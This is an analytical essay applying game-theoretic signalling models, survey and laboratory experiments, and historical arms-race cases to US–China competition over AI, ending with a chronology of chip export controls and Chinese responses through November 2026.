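If a state cannot tell whether a rival's AI programme is peaceful by looking at the programme, it has to judge the rival government by what that government does and what it is willing to give up. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to work out how much such conduct can reveal. His models explain how two sensible governments can grow more suspicious of each other and how they might come to trust each other.

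### Why a build-up can rationally increase suspicion

Scholars often blame spirals on psychological bias, such as Acheson's belief that China could see American troops meant it no harm. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, found that a build-up can increase suspicion even when nobody is biased, as long as expansionist states build up more often than security seekers do.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is a security seeker. It expects a security seeker to build up its forces with probability 0.6, and an expansionist state to do so with probability 0.95. If it then sees a build-up, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

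(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.36 / 0.74 ≈ 0.49

The fraction divides the probability that the rival is a security seeker and builds by the probability that a rival of either kind builds. The government's estimate of the probability that the rival is a security seeker began above the trust threshold of 0.5 and is now just below it, so the government will race too. If the rival had held back, the estimate would have risen to about 0.92.

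A security seeker might build weapons because it is afraid. In Kydd's model, some security seekers trust the other side and some fear it, and an observer who sees the weapons cannot tell whether fear prompted them. Each government is therefore unsure both what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it. Kydd included the second uncertainty because the spiral depends on it. If the government in the example knew that every security seeker was frightened enough to build, the same build-up would barely move its estimate, leaving it at about 61%.

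American officials who see China spend more on military AI should therefore ask how frightened Chinese leaders already were. Officials who assume that a peaceful China would feel safe will overestimate what the spending shows about China's ambition. The fear that Zeng found among Chinese strategists makes the spending weaker evidence of ambition.

### What makes a signal credible

A costly signal works in the opposite direction. It is an act that a security seeker is more willing to take than an expansionist state. Suppose trust starts at 0.4, and a security seeker would send the signal with probability 0.9 and an expansionist state with probability 0.3. After seeing it, the observer's trust is:

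(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

That much trust justifies restraint if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8, as it was when restraining alone would be a catastrophe. Reaching 0.8 in one step would require a signal that an expansionist state sends no more than 15% of the time. A second signal as good as the first would raise trust to about 0.86, but only if it were independent evidence. It might not be, because an expansionist state that has already made sacrifices to deceive may well do so again.

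A government that expected this signal and did not get it should lower its trust from 40% to about 9%.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. He applies this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million soldiers and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up those divisions.

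Deciding how much to risk is difficult. A concession with no military value doesn't show that a state wants only security, because an expansionist state would make it too, and even a security seeker would refuse to make a very large one. Kydd therefore uses a game with two rounds, in which a state can take a limited risk first and learn something before the larger decision.

In the first payoff table, a security seeker gets 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, while an expansionist state gets 2 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone. Suppose trust is only one in three, too low for restraint in a single round. The totals below show what each kind of state can expect over two rounds if its rival takes restraint in the first round as proof of good intentions.

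| First-round stakes, compared with the second round | Security seeker restrains first | Security seeker races first | Expansionist restrains first | Expansionist races first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 1.77 | 1.13 | 1.73 | 1.17 |
| Equal | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Three times as large | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

When the first round hardly matters, even an expansionist state restrains itself so that it can exploit a trusting rival in the second, and its restraint therefore doesn't show that it wants only security. When the first round matters too much, both kinds of state race. When the two rounds matter equally, only the security seeker restrains itself, so a rival can tell which kind of state it faces.

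When the level of trust, t, is below one half, this separation happens if the first round is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times as important as the second. At t = 1/3, the range runs from 0.67 to 2. It never disappears, however low trust falls, and Kydd concluded that security seekers can always find some way to reassure each other. But the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25 at t = 0.1, and no government could judge the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely.

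### A laboratory test

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and gave each the preferences of a security seeker or an expansionist. Players knew their own type and the probability that the other player was a security seeker, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

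The second round used the payoffs in the first table, divided by three and paid in dollars. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much. Between the rounds, each player guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

Signals worked as Kydd expected. Security seekers made up less than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. Players also trusted first-round cooperation more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

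But pairs of security seekers cooperated far less than the model predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, all of them should have ended up cooperating. Cooperation peaked at a little over 40% with all levels of trust combined, and at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, between 60% and 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate at moderate stakes.

Risk aversion may explain some of this, but many players were also too pessimistic. Security seekers defected in the first round 43% of the time in situations where cooperating would have paid better. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, for example, players earned an average of 91 cents if they cooperated in the first round and 65 cents if they defected. In comparable situations, players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, while those who cooperated did so 79% of the time.

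Yoder and Haynes see some support here for offensive realism, the view that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They reject it as an account of what rational states must do, but think it describes how some people behave. Policymakers may reason better than students do, but the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments don't.

### When a peaceful act looks hostile

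In the laboratory, every player saw correctly what the other had done, but governments often do not. For example, one country might delay training a powerful model while the other sees busy data centres and assumes that training has gone ahead.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study two states that deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. The outcome depends on whether both know about the mistake. If they do, two security seekers eventually settle into peace. The state whose act was misread understands why its rival has turned hostile, so it keeps trusting the rival and acting peacefully until the rival reads its actions correctly.

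If one state mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one and the other doesn't know it, both can become trapped in hostility. Suppose expansionist states always act aggressively, 5% of peaceful acts look hostile, and each state starts out 80% sure that the other wants only security.

1. The first state acts peacefully, but the second misreads the act. Its trust falls from 80% to about 17%, and it responds with a hostile act.
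2. The first state sees this hostility and does not know what caused it. It allows for a mistake by either side, but its trust still falls to about 28%.
3. With the payoffs in the first table, both figures are too low for restraint. Each state now acts aggressively, and the other's aggression gives it no reason to change its mind.

Better intelligence does not necessarily solve the problem. If only 1% of peaceful acts looked hostile, mistakes would be rarer, but each would damage trust more. After one, the second state's trust would fall to about 4%, because it would consider a mistake very unlikely.

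Kydd had expected tragic conflicts between security seekers to be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this may not hold when states interact over a long time. In a version of their model where each side remembers only the other's latest move, conflict comes and goes. After enough time, neither side can infer much about the other from the conflict, since a small mistake could have started it, so one side tries peace again. They compare this with the wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which repeatedly stopped and restarted from 1851.

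One strong assumption behind these results is that states care only about the present round, so they never accept a small loss now to test whether a hostile rival might respond to kindness. Real governments sometimes accept such losses. The model is more convincing about the value of telling a rival how one has interpreted its actions. For example, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China saw a significant escalation, and each side blamed the other for what followed.

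### Whether seeing the rival's point of view helps

Governments may misread each other because they overlook each other's fears. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested whether imagining the rival's position helps, using parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. The experiments found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation.

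*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reviews the study and explains that the effect of perspective-taking depended on what people already believed about the adversary. An American who imagines the world from Beijing's position can come to see China as frightened and try to reassure it. But one who already thinks China is hostile may imagine a determined enemy making plans, and conclude that the United States needs more weapons. Perspective-taking can therefore strengthen a person's belief in whichever of Jervis's models they started with.

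Domestic politics can also affect the result. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, after telling some of them to consider the view of China's or India's leader. The instruction increased support for cooperation only among people with particular partisan leanings. More encouragingly, *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of data from experiments in China and the United States, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. It also found that nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views.

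People may also try to understand a rival and fail. Landau-Wells ran an experiment with 839 Americans. Half described why they thought climate change or illegal immigration was dangerous, and the other half guessed what people worried about the issue would say. Guessers who shared the worry were fairly accurate, but the rest did no better than chance. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly help them. Since these participants were judging other Americans on familiar subjects, an American official who finds it absurd that anyone should fear the United States will probably do worse at guessing what frightens Beijing.

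In *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a research review for the US Army War College, Allison Abbe writes that competition makes an accurate view of the other side more valuable but also makes people more biased. Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be becoming as negative. Americans also tend to assume that others see things as they do. In one experiment, a partner asked participants to move objects on a grid, some of which the partner could not see. About 65% of the American students moved the wrong object or had to ask which one the partner meant, but only one Chinese student did. A similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the cultural difference may depend on the task.

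Abbe wants officials to keep trying to understand China by looking for evidence that could prove their picture of it wrong. She recommends training, language study and contact with foreign armed forces. This seems better than relying on imagination alone, since more effort does not correct a false picture without new information.

Reminding people of reassuring facts may not help much either. Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that might calm the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fears feed the other's. None easily reduced people's sense of threat. But a survey reminder is a very weak treatment, and an inspector's report from inside a Chinese data centre might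 have more effect.

### From the public to leaders

None of these studies tested the people in Washington or Beijing who would have to interpret an AI signal. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the difference in how the two groups make decisions. Many of the gaps in their attitudes came from differences in the makeup of the groups rather than from elites' expertise.

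In an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Kertzer and two colleagues found that costly signals changed leaders' judgement of how determined an adversary was. How credible the leaders found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. This suggests that a Chinese gesture would persuade some American officials but not others, even if they all had the same intelligence. However, the experiment tested signals of resolve, and a state may find it harder to convince a rival that it is peaceful.

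Leaders also decide in groups and under pressure. In another experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information. Separate studies, including a text analysis of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War, found that quick, intuitive thinking favours the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. A reassuring signal is therefore likely to have less effect during a crisis than in calmer times.

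The sender may not realise this. Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong found in a 2016 study that players with high resolve were more willing to pay for a signal, but that the receivers did not give way as the senders expected. His experiments concerned threats, but a government that gives something up as a peaceful gesture could be disappointed in the same way, and might take the lack of response as proof of hostility.

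### Ranking signals about AI

Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes signals by when the sender incurs costs and whether it can avoid them. Tied hands impose a cost only if the sender breaks its word. The sender incurs sunk costs at the start, whatever happens later, and instalment costs over time. It also incurs reducible costs at the start, but can recover some of them by behaving as it promised. In his experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

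*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Public commitments on AI policy tie a government's hands. Spending on testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing verification, including accounting for how data centres use their chips, is an instalment cost. Investment in interpretable AI models is a reducible cost, since the models may be useful later.

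A signal is evidence that a state wants only security to the extent that sending it would hurt an expansionist state more than a security seeker. The table ranks four possible signals by this difference. Its probabilities are illustrative, and the order is easier to defend than the numbers.

| Signal | Cost to an expansionist state | Security seeker sends it | Expansionist sends it | Trust afterwards, from 40% |
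|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of peaceful aims | Almost none, unless someone can punish a broken promise | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Published safety tests | Money and some delay, but little military power | 90% | 70% | 46% |
| Continuing outside inspection | Loss of secrecy, and early warning for its rivals | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Verified limits on computing | Loss of the means to win a race | 40% | 5% | 84% |

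Declarations are the weakest signal because an expansionist state has every reason to make them too. They would be more credible if leaders lost support at home for breaking them. Quek has studied the political losses that leaders suffer for entering a conflict after promising not to, and thinks these losses could help states reassure each other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is more doubtful because a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to a rival. An American president who promised to slow down AI and then sped it up to beat China might even gain support. A law would be a somewhat stronger signal than a speech because it is harder to undo.

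Published safety tests are weak evidence of a state's aims, because an expansionist state would fear losing control of its AI too. A test of whether a model helps criminals build weapons also provides no evidence of what the country's own army does with a version without safeguards.

Inspection is more informative because it could expose a secret bid for superintelligence. But a state that wants only security might also refuse inspectors to protect its secrets, so a refusal does not prove that a state is hiding a weapons programme. Inspectors could also miss an undeclared site.

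Limits on computing come first because they would take away something an expansionist state needs. Many security seekers would also refuse them, for fear that the rival would cheat, so a refusal should lower trust only from 40% to about 30%, based on the figures in the table.

How much a state gives up by accepting a limit also depends on which state it is. Because the United States has more computing power, a cap at China's present level would remove most of the American lead without constraining China for now. A Chinese offer of such a cap would therefore be weak evidence of China's aims, while American acceptance would be strong evidence of American aims. China could send a stronger signal by opening its largest data centres to inspectors, or by accepting a limit low enough to constrain it as its chip supply grew.

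Kydd's two-round game suggests starting with a signal weaker than the strongest one. Inspection of a few large sites, or a verified pause in one kind of training, would risk less than a cap on all computing and would still be awkward for a state planning a secret bid. If trust is very low, though, even these steps may be more than either government will accept.

### Why a rising state's restraint proves little

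A state may behave well because it is weak. Yoder argues that earlier models of reassurance were too optimistic because they left out shifts in power. A rising state with aggressive aims has good reason to cooperate while stronger states can still punish it or hold it back. If it showed its aims too early, it might never become strong enough to achieve them. A rising state's restraint is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once it has more freedom.

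In the early 2000s, China cooperated with American-led institutions and made few attempts to change the international order. Some observers pointed out that an ambitious China would have behaved the same way, since cooperation protected its economic growth. American governments stayed uncertain about its aims and hedged.

A state's strength can greatly affect how much its restraint raises trust. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a state wants only security, and that such a state would restrain its AI programme 90% of the time. If an expansionist state too weak to win would also hold back 85% of the time, seeing restraint raises the rival's estimate only to 41%. If an expansionist state strong enough to win would hold back only 20% of the time, seeing restraint raises the estimate to 75%.

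A rising state can also look more hostile than it is. Yoder notes that a weaker country with peaceful aims may leave a stronger one to maintain international institutions and open markets. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for free trade, because Americans could sell in British markets without opening their own. Similarly, a China that contributed little to international work on AI safety might be hostile, or might just be content to let others do it.

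Disputes on other subjects make the signals harder to read. China and the United States each want to convince the other that they would fight over Taiwan, but on AI each might want to look accommodating. An observer who sees a new military AI system cannot be sure which message its owner meant to send.

The objection applies to the United States as well as to China, the obvious rising state. If American AI improved so quickly that China could no longer threaten retaliation, Washington would have more freedom to act than it has now. American restraint while China can still retaliate is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would behave with a decisive advantage.

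Yoder's argument still allows for some reassurance. The greediest states usually pursue their aims immediately, so a rival that shows restraint is less likely to be one of them. A signal is also better evidence of future behavior if it limits what the state can do later. A one-year pause in training leaves an expansionist state free to wait and resume when it is stronger. Permanent inspectors and a cap that still binds after its chip supply grows would make that plan much harder to carry out, even under a later, more ambitious leader.

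## Whether threats and alarm have restrained or provoked

The United States and China have often pressured each other over AI and rarely offered reassurance. Since October 2022 the United States has repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China has restricted exports of minerals that American factories need. Officials and executives have also described the rival country's AI as a grave danger.

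The deterrence model predicts that firm, early American pressure will make Beijing more cautious and that any relaxation will bring new demands. The spiral model predicts that pressure will frighten or anger Beijing, leading it to retaliate and speed up its own AI programme, while relaxation will calm it. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" that fits the spiral model, in which a cornered China responds to increasingly harsh American controls by looking for leverage, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait.

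The models also differ on whether a public warning alone can provoke a rival. A warning should not make a knowingly expansionist rival more hostile, as in the deterrence model, but it could frighten a rival that thinks of itself as peaceful, as in the spiral model.

Retaliation alone is fairly weak evidence for either model. A frightened state would hit back, but so would an expansionist one that expected its rival to give way. China's response to relaxed US controls is therefore more informative than its response to tighter ones.

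### Three kinds of threat framing

Threat framing means describing a rival or a technology as a grave danger to national security. People may use "the AI threat" to mean any of three dangers.

Some American warnings about AI present the rival itself as the danger. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned in 2024 that a China with the lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons. Other warnings present falling behind as the danger, even if the rival is no worse than other countries. Mark Zuckerberg used this framing in 2018, when he told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The 2025 AI Action Plan used it on a larger scale. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs,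 the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

The remaining danger is the technology, which could harm both countries. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment say officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the race, and they answer that "artificial intelligence is winning". The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control used the same framing in China.

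The payoff tables show why the difference matters. When racing alone was the best outcome for a state, restraint paid only if p × d was at least 1, where p was the probability that the rival would restrain itself, d was the loss from a shared catastrophe, and 1 was the gain from racing. If g stands for that gain, the rule becomes

p × d ≥ g

Describing the rival as the danger lowers p, describing defeat as the danger raises g, and describing the technology as the danger raises d. Suppose a government starts with p = 0.5, d = 3 and g = 1. Restraint is the better choice, because pd is 1.5, which is more than g. If speeches about the rival lower p to 0.3, pd falls to 0.9 and the government races. It also races if p stays at 0.5 but speeches about defeat double g to 2. If alarm about the technology raises d to 5 while g stays at 1, restraint is the better choice even when p is only 0.3.

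American companies' warnings to Washington about falling behind can provoke China in a way that neither model covers. Werner points out that Chinese leaders can hear these warnings too. Talk of permanent defeat gives them a reason to catch up or to stop the country in the lead, whether they are motivated by fear or greed.

Each side can suspect that warnings about the technology are a trick, even though these should be the safest of the three. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent turned the warning back into one about rivals, replying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. China's commerce ministry was just as suspicious of Amodei's proposal for a slowdown.

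### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the strong version of the story almost entirely in the West. Many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

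In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue, as Chan does, that Beijing has not made AGI a priority. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors then traced the American side of the story in a study of April 2026, *When the Chips Are Down*. One of them set out much of its evidence in Transformer:

- In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
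- Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to armed forces, cited China in arguing for more Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.
- In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
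- OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that OpenAI has used the race to argue against limits on training AI with copyrighted material. Speakers also invoked the race in Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme. One speaker cautioned the senators against copying Chinese regulation.

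This is good evidence that the story was useful to the people telling it. As Samm Sacks of the think tank New America put it, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The same evidence does less to show that they caused the policy, because lobbyists often repeat what officials already believe. A financial interest also does not make a warning false.

The interested parties also wanted different policies. Anthropic cited the race as a reason to keep chips from China, while Nvidia cited it as a reason to sell them there, so that the world would keep using American technology. The Biden administration said it was tightening export controls to win the race, and the Trump administration gave the same reason for loosening some of them. Talk of a race made it easier to argue for almost any policy, but it did not determine how much pressure Washington put on Beijing.

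Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious charge is that the fiction of a US–China race to AGI could bring about a real one. Chinese policy shows little sign of this so far. China's "AI Plus" initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Nearly nine years after Altman's warning, Beijing had still not pooled its computing power for a national project. American talk may have made Chinese officials more suspicious without persuading them to join a race to AGI. They may also have dismissed it as salesmanship, as the American official did. A delayed effect is still possible, particularly now that some Chinese companies are interested in self-improving AI.

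### The German atomic bomb and the missile gap

Governments have raced against imaginary competitors before. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, and Christian Ruhl warn that fears of a race can be overblown and costly. They use Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not suit the danger a state actually faces. Belfield's two main examples come from the nuclear age.

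In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project had fled Europe and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Their fear was reasonable because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a large programme. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project grew to 0.4% of US output in its peak year. The first test came in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though nobody can know when they would otherwise have arrived.

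The Americans correctly judged Hitler's aims but overestimated his atomic bomb programme. Even a thoroughly expansionist state may not be racing for a particular weapon. Starting the Manhattan Project was still defensible, because the Allies could not rule out a German bomb, which could have been a catastrophe. Continuing with so little change after that reason had gone is harder to defend. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up, but hardly anyone followed him.

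A country that arms against one rival can frighten another, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. The project did not provoke Germany, which knew little about it, but it alarmed the Soviet Union, whose spies had followed it closely. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima.

Fear of a missile gap began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. A month later the Gaither Report, prepared for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. American analysts predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by about 1960 and thousands soon after, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who was working on nuclear war plans at RAND, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that he and a colleague turned down RAND's generous pension because they did not expect to live to collect it.

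In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, as Ellsberg recalls it, against about forty American ones. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but had decided in 1958 not to build many of the early models. Ellsberg saw that this also undermined the belief that the Soviet Union was bent on conquest, because a state with that aim would not have passed up its one chance to gain the means for a disarming strike.

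By then the United States was building missiles quickly, and the Soviet Union began a large build-up a few years later. This fits the spiral model, although Khrushchev's bluffing did much to start the arms race. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, the Kennedy administration announced in a speech that the missile gap did not exist. Belfield notes that the speech may have looked like a deliberate humiliation. It cannot have caused the huge Soviet bomb test nine days later, because Khrushchev had already announced the test, though the two are sometimes linked.

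American governments can check some claims about China more easily than Eisenhower could check claims about Soviet missiles, because satellite images show the size of China's data centres, though governments can't use those images to judge the quality of its algorithms.

### When alarm was justified

Belfield offers these cases as warnings and does not claim they are typical. Anyone who looked only at these cases would conclude that alarm was always a mistake.

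Winston Churchill and others were largely right when they warned from 1934 that Hitler was building bombers that could reach London. Britain began work on radar in 1935 and ordered modern fighters, and both helped it survive in 1940. Hitler's plans did not depend on British fighters, whereas the spiral model would have predicted that rearmament made Germany more hostile. Radar and short-range fighters were also poorly suited to attacking Germany, so Britain could have built them at little political risk even if it had misjudged Hitler.

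Alarm did harm in this case too. By 1938 British officials greatly overestimated what German bombers could do to London, and their fear strengthened the argument for giving way at Munich. Exaggerating a rival's power can lead to concessions as well as an arms race.

The United States misplaced its trust in the Soviet Union over biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon's restraint was sincere, but it did not persuade Moscow, partly because Moscow had no way to inspect American laboratories.

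For AI, the British case suggests responding to alarm first with measures that would be worth having even if the rival were not racing, such as repairing software and protecting model weights from theft. A crash programme to build superintelligence is more like the Manhattan Project, because it creates the danger whether or not the rival is racing.

### Chip controls and Chinese responses since 2022

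The chip controls are a better test of the models than speeches are, because both sides gave up trade to apply pressure. The table lists the main American steps, what China did next, and which model would have predicted it.

| Date | American step | Chinese response | Which model predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and the tools to make them | Complains to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 bars chips made by the American company Micron from critical infrastructure and requires licences to export gallium and germanium | Spiral, though the response was slow |
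| October 2023 | Extends the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Three days later, announces export permits for graphite | Spiral |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more organisations | The next day, bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Spiral |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, then stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths, before the H20 ban became public | Spiral, but mostly in response to tariffs |
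| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Summons Nvidia over possible security flaws and discourages purchases | Neither |
| September 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | In October, announces sweeping controls on rare earths | Both |
| October–November 2025 | Suspends the ownership rule for a year as part of a truce | Suspends the October controls and the ban on the three minerals | Spiral, running in reverse |
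| December 2025 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Holds up purchases | Neither |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Promises "necessary measures" | Spiral, so far only in words |

China answered every round of tightening with retaliation or the threat of it, and no round made Beijing visibly more willing to accept American terms, which counts against the deterrence model. China's measures also grew broader. In 2023 it required export licences, in 2024 it banned exports to one country, and in October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value. Beijing copied this method from Washington, which had long applied its chip rules to foreign goods made with American technology. The October rules also called for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for advanced chips or for AI with military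 uses.

The deterrence model can explain that October announcement equally well if China is the expansionist state. The rare-earth export licences China began requiring in April had caused shortages at car factories, and within a few months Washington had lowered tariffs and allowed H20 sales again. Beijing might have concluded that its threats worked and tried a bigger one. The timing also fits the spiral explanation, in which Beijing was responding to the new ownership rule that brought thousands more Chinese companies under American restrictions.

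The terms Beijing accepted are a little more informative. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Both governments suspended their newest restrictions, and Washington cut some tariffs. China did not insist that Washington end its 2022 chip controls. An expansionist state that believed it had the upper hand might have demanded more, though it could also have been saving its leverage for later.

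The truce required little trust because both sides knew they could hurt each other. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. Threats restrained both governments here, but this was ordinary deterrence between two states with similar power to do harm, not evidence for the deterrence model.

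### What happened when Washington relaxed

The decisions to allow chip sales should have been the best test, since the models disagree so clearly about concessions. China's response fitted neither.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that many American security experts objected when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. The administration planned to take 15% of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei described selling such chips as "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an advantage in spreading AI based on American technology, according to the same article, but neither she nor Amodei expected that China might not want the chips.

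Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged hidden security flaws in its H20 chip, and the company denied the allegation. An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) argues that the truth of the accusation mattered less than the signal it sent. It predicts that China will restrict official purchases and push harder for a domestic industry.

The way Washington presented the concession may have contributed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting and moved to discourage purchases. David Sacks made the same argument more politely, saying it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. A Chinese official would hardly find such a sale reassuring, because its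 stated purpose was to keep China dependent.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government this time taking 25% of the revenue. The chip was far more capable than the H20, so the decision revived the dispute about cumulative assets. Opponents said it would help Chinese laboratories catch up, and supporters said that refusing would hand the market to Huawei. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that the H200 was not permitted. In May, according to the headline cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), Reuters reported that Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies while Nvidia's chief executive was still looking for a breakthrough.

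Beijing's hesitation over the chips makes more sense if it mainly feared dependence, since a supplier that has cut off a chip once can do it again. An emboldened China should have taken the chips and asked for better ones, while a China frightened of US intentions might have welcomed them as a sign of goodwill. Fear of dependence is closer to the spiral model, but selling more chips does not relieve it. A promise that Washington could not easily reverse might work better, though it may be hard to find one.

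### The tightening before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Data centres anywhere in the world now need American approval to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need licences to ship the best chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Chinese companies can still rent capacity inside the United States, and can use foreign capacity for systems that recommend content.

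Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power abroad, so the rule threatened one of their main ways around the earlier controls. China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the understanding between the two countries and called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports. Beijing could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November.

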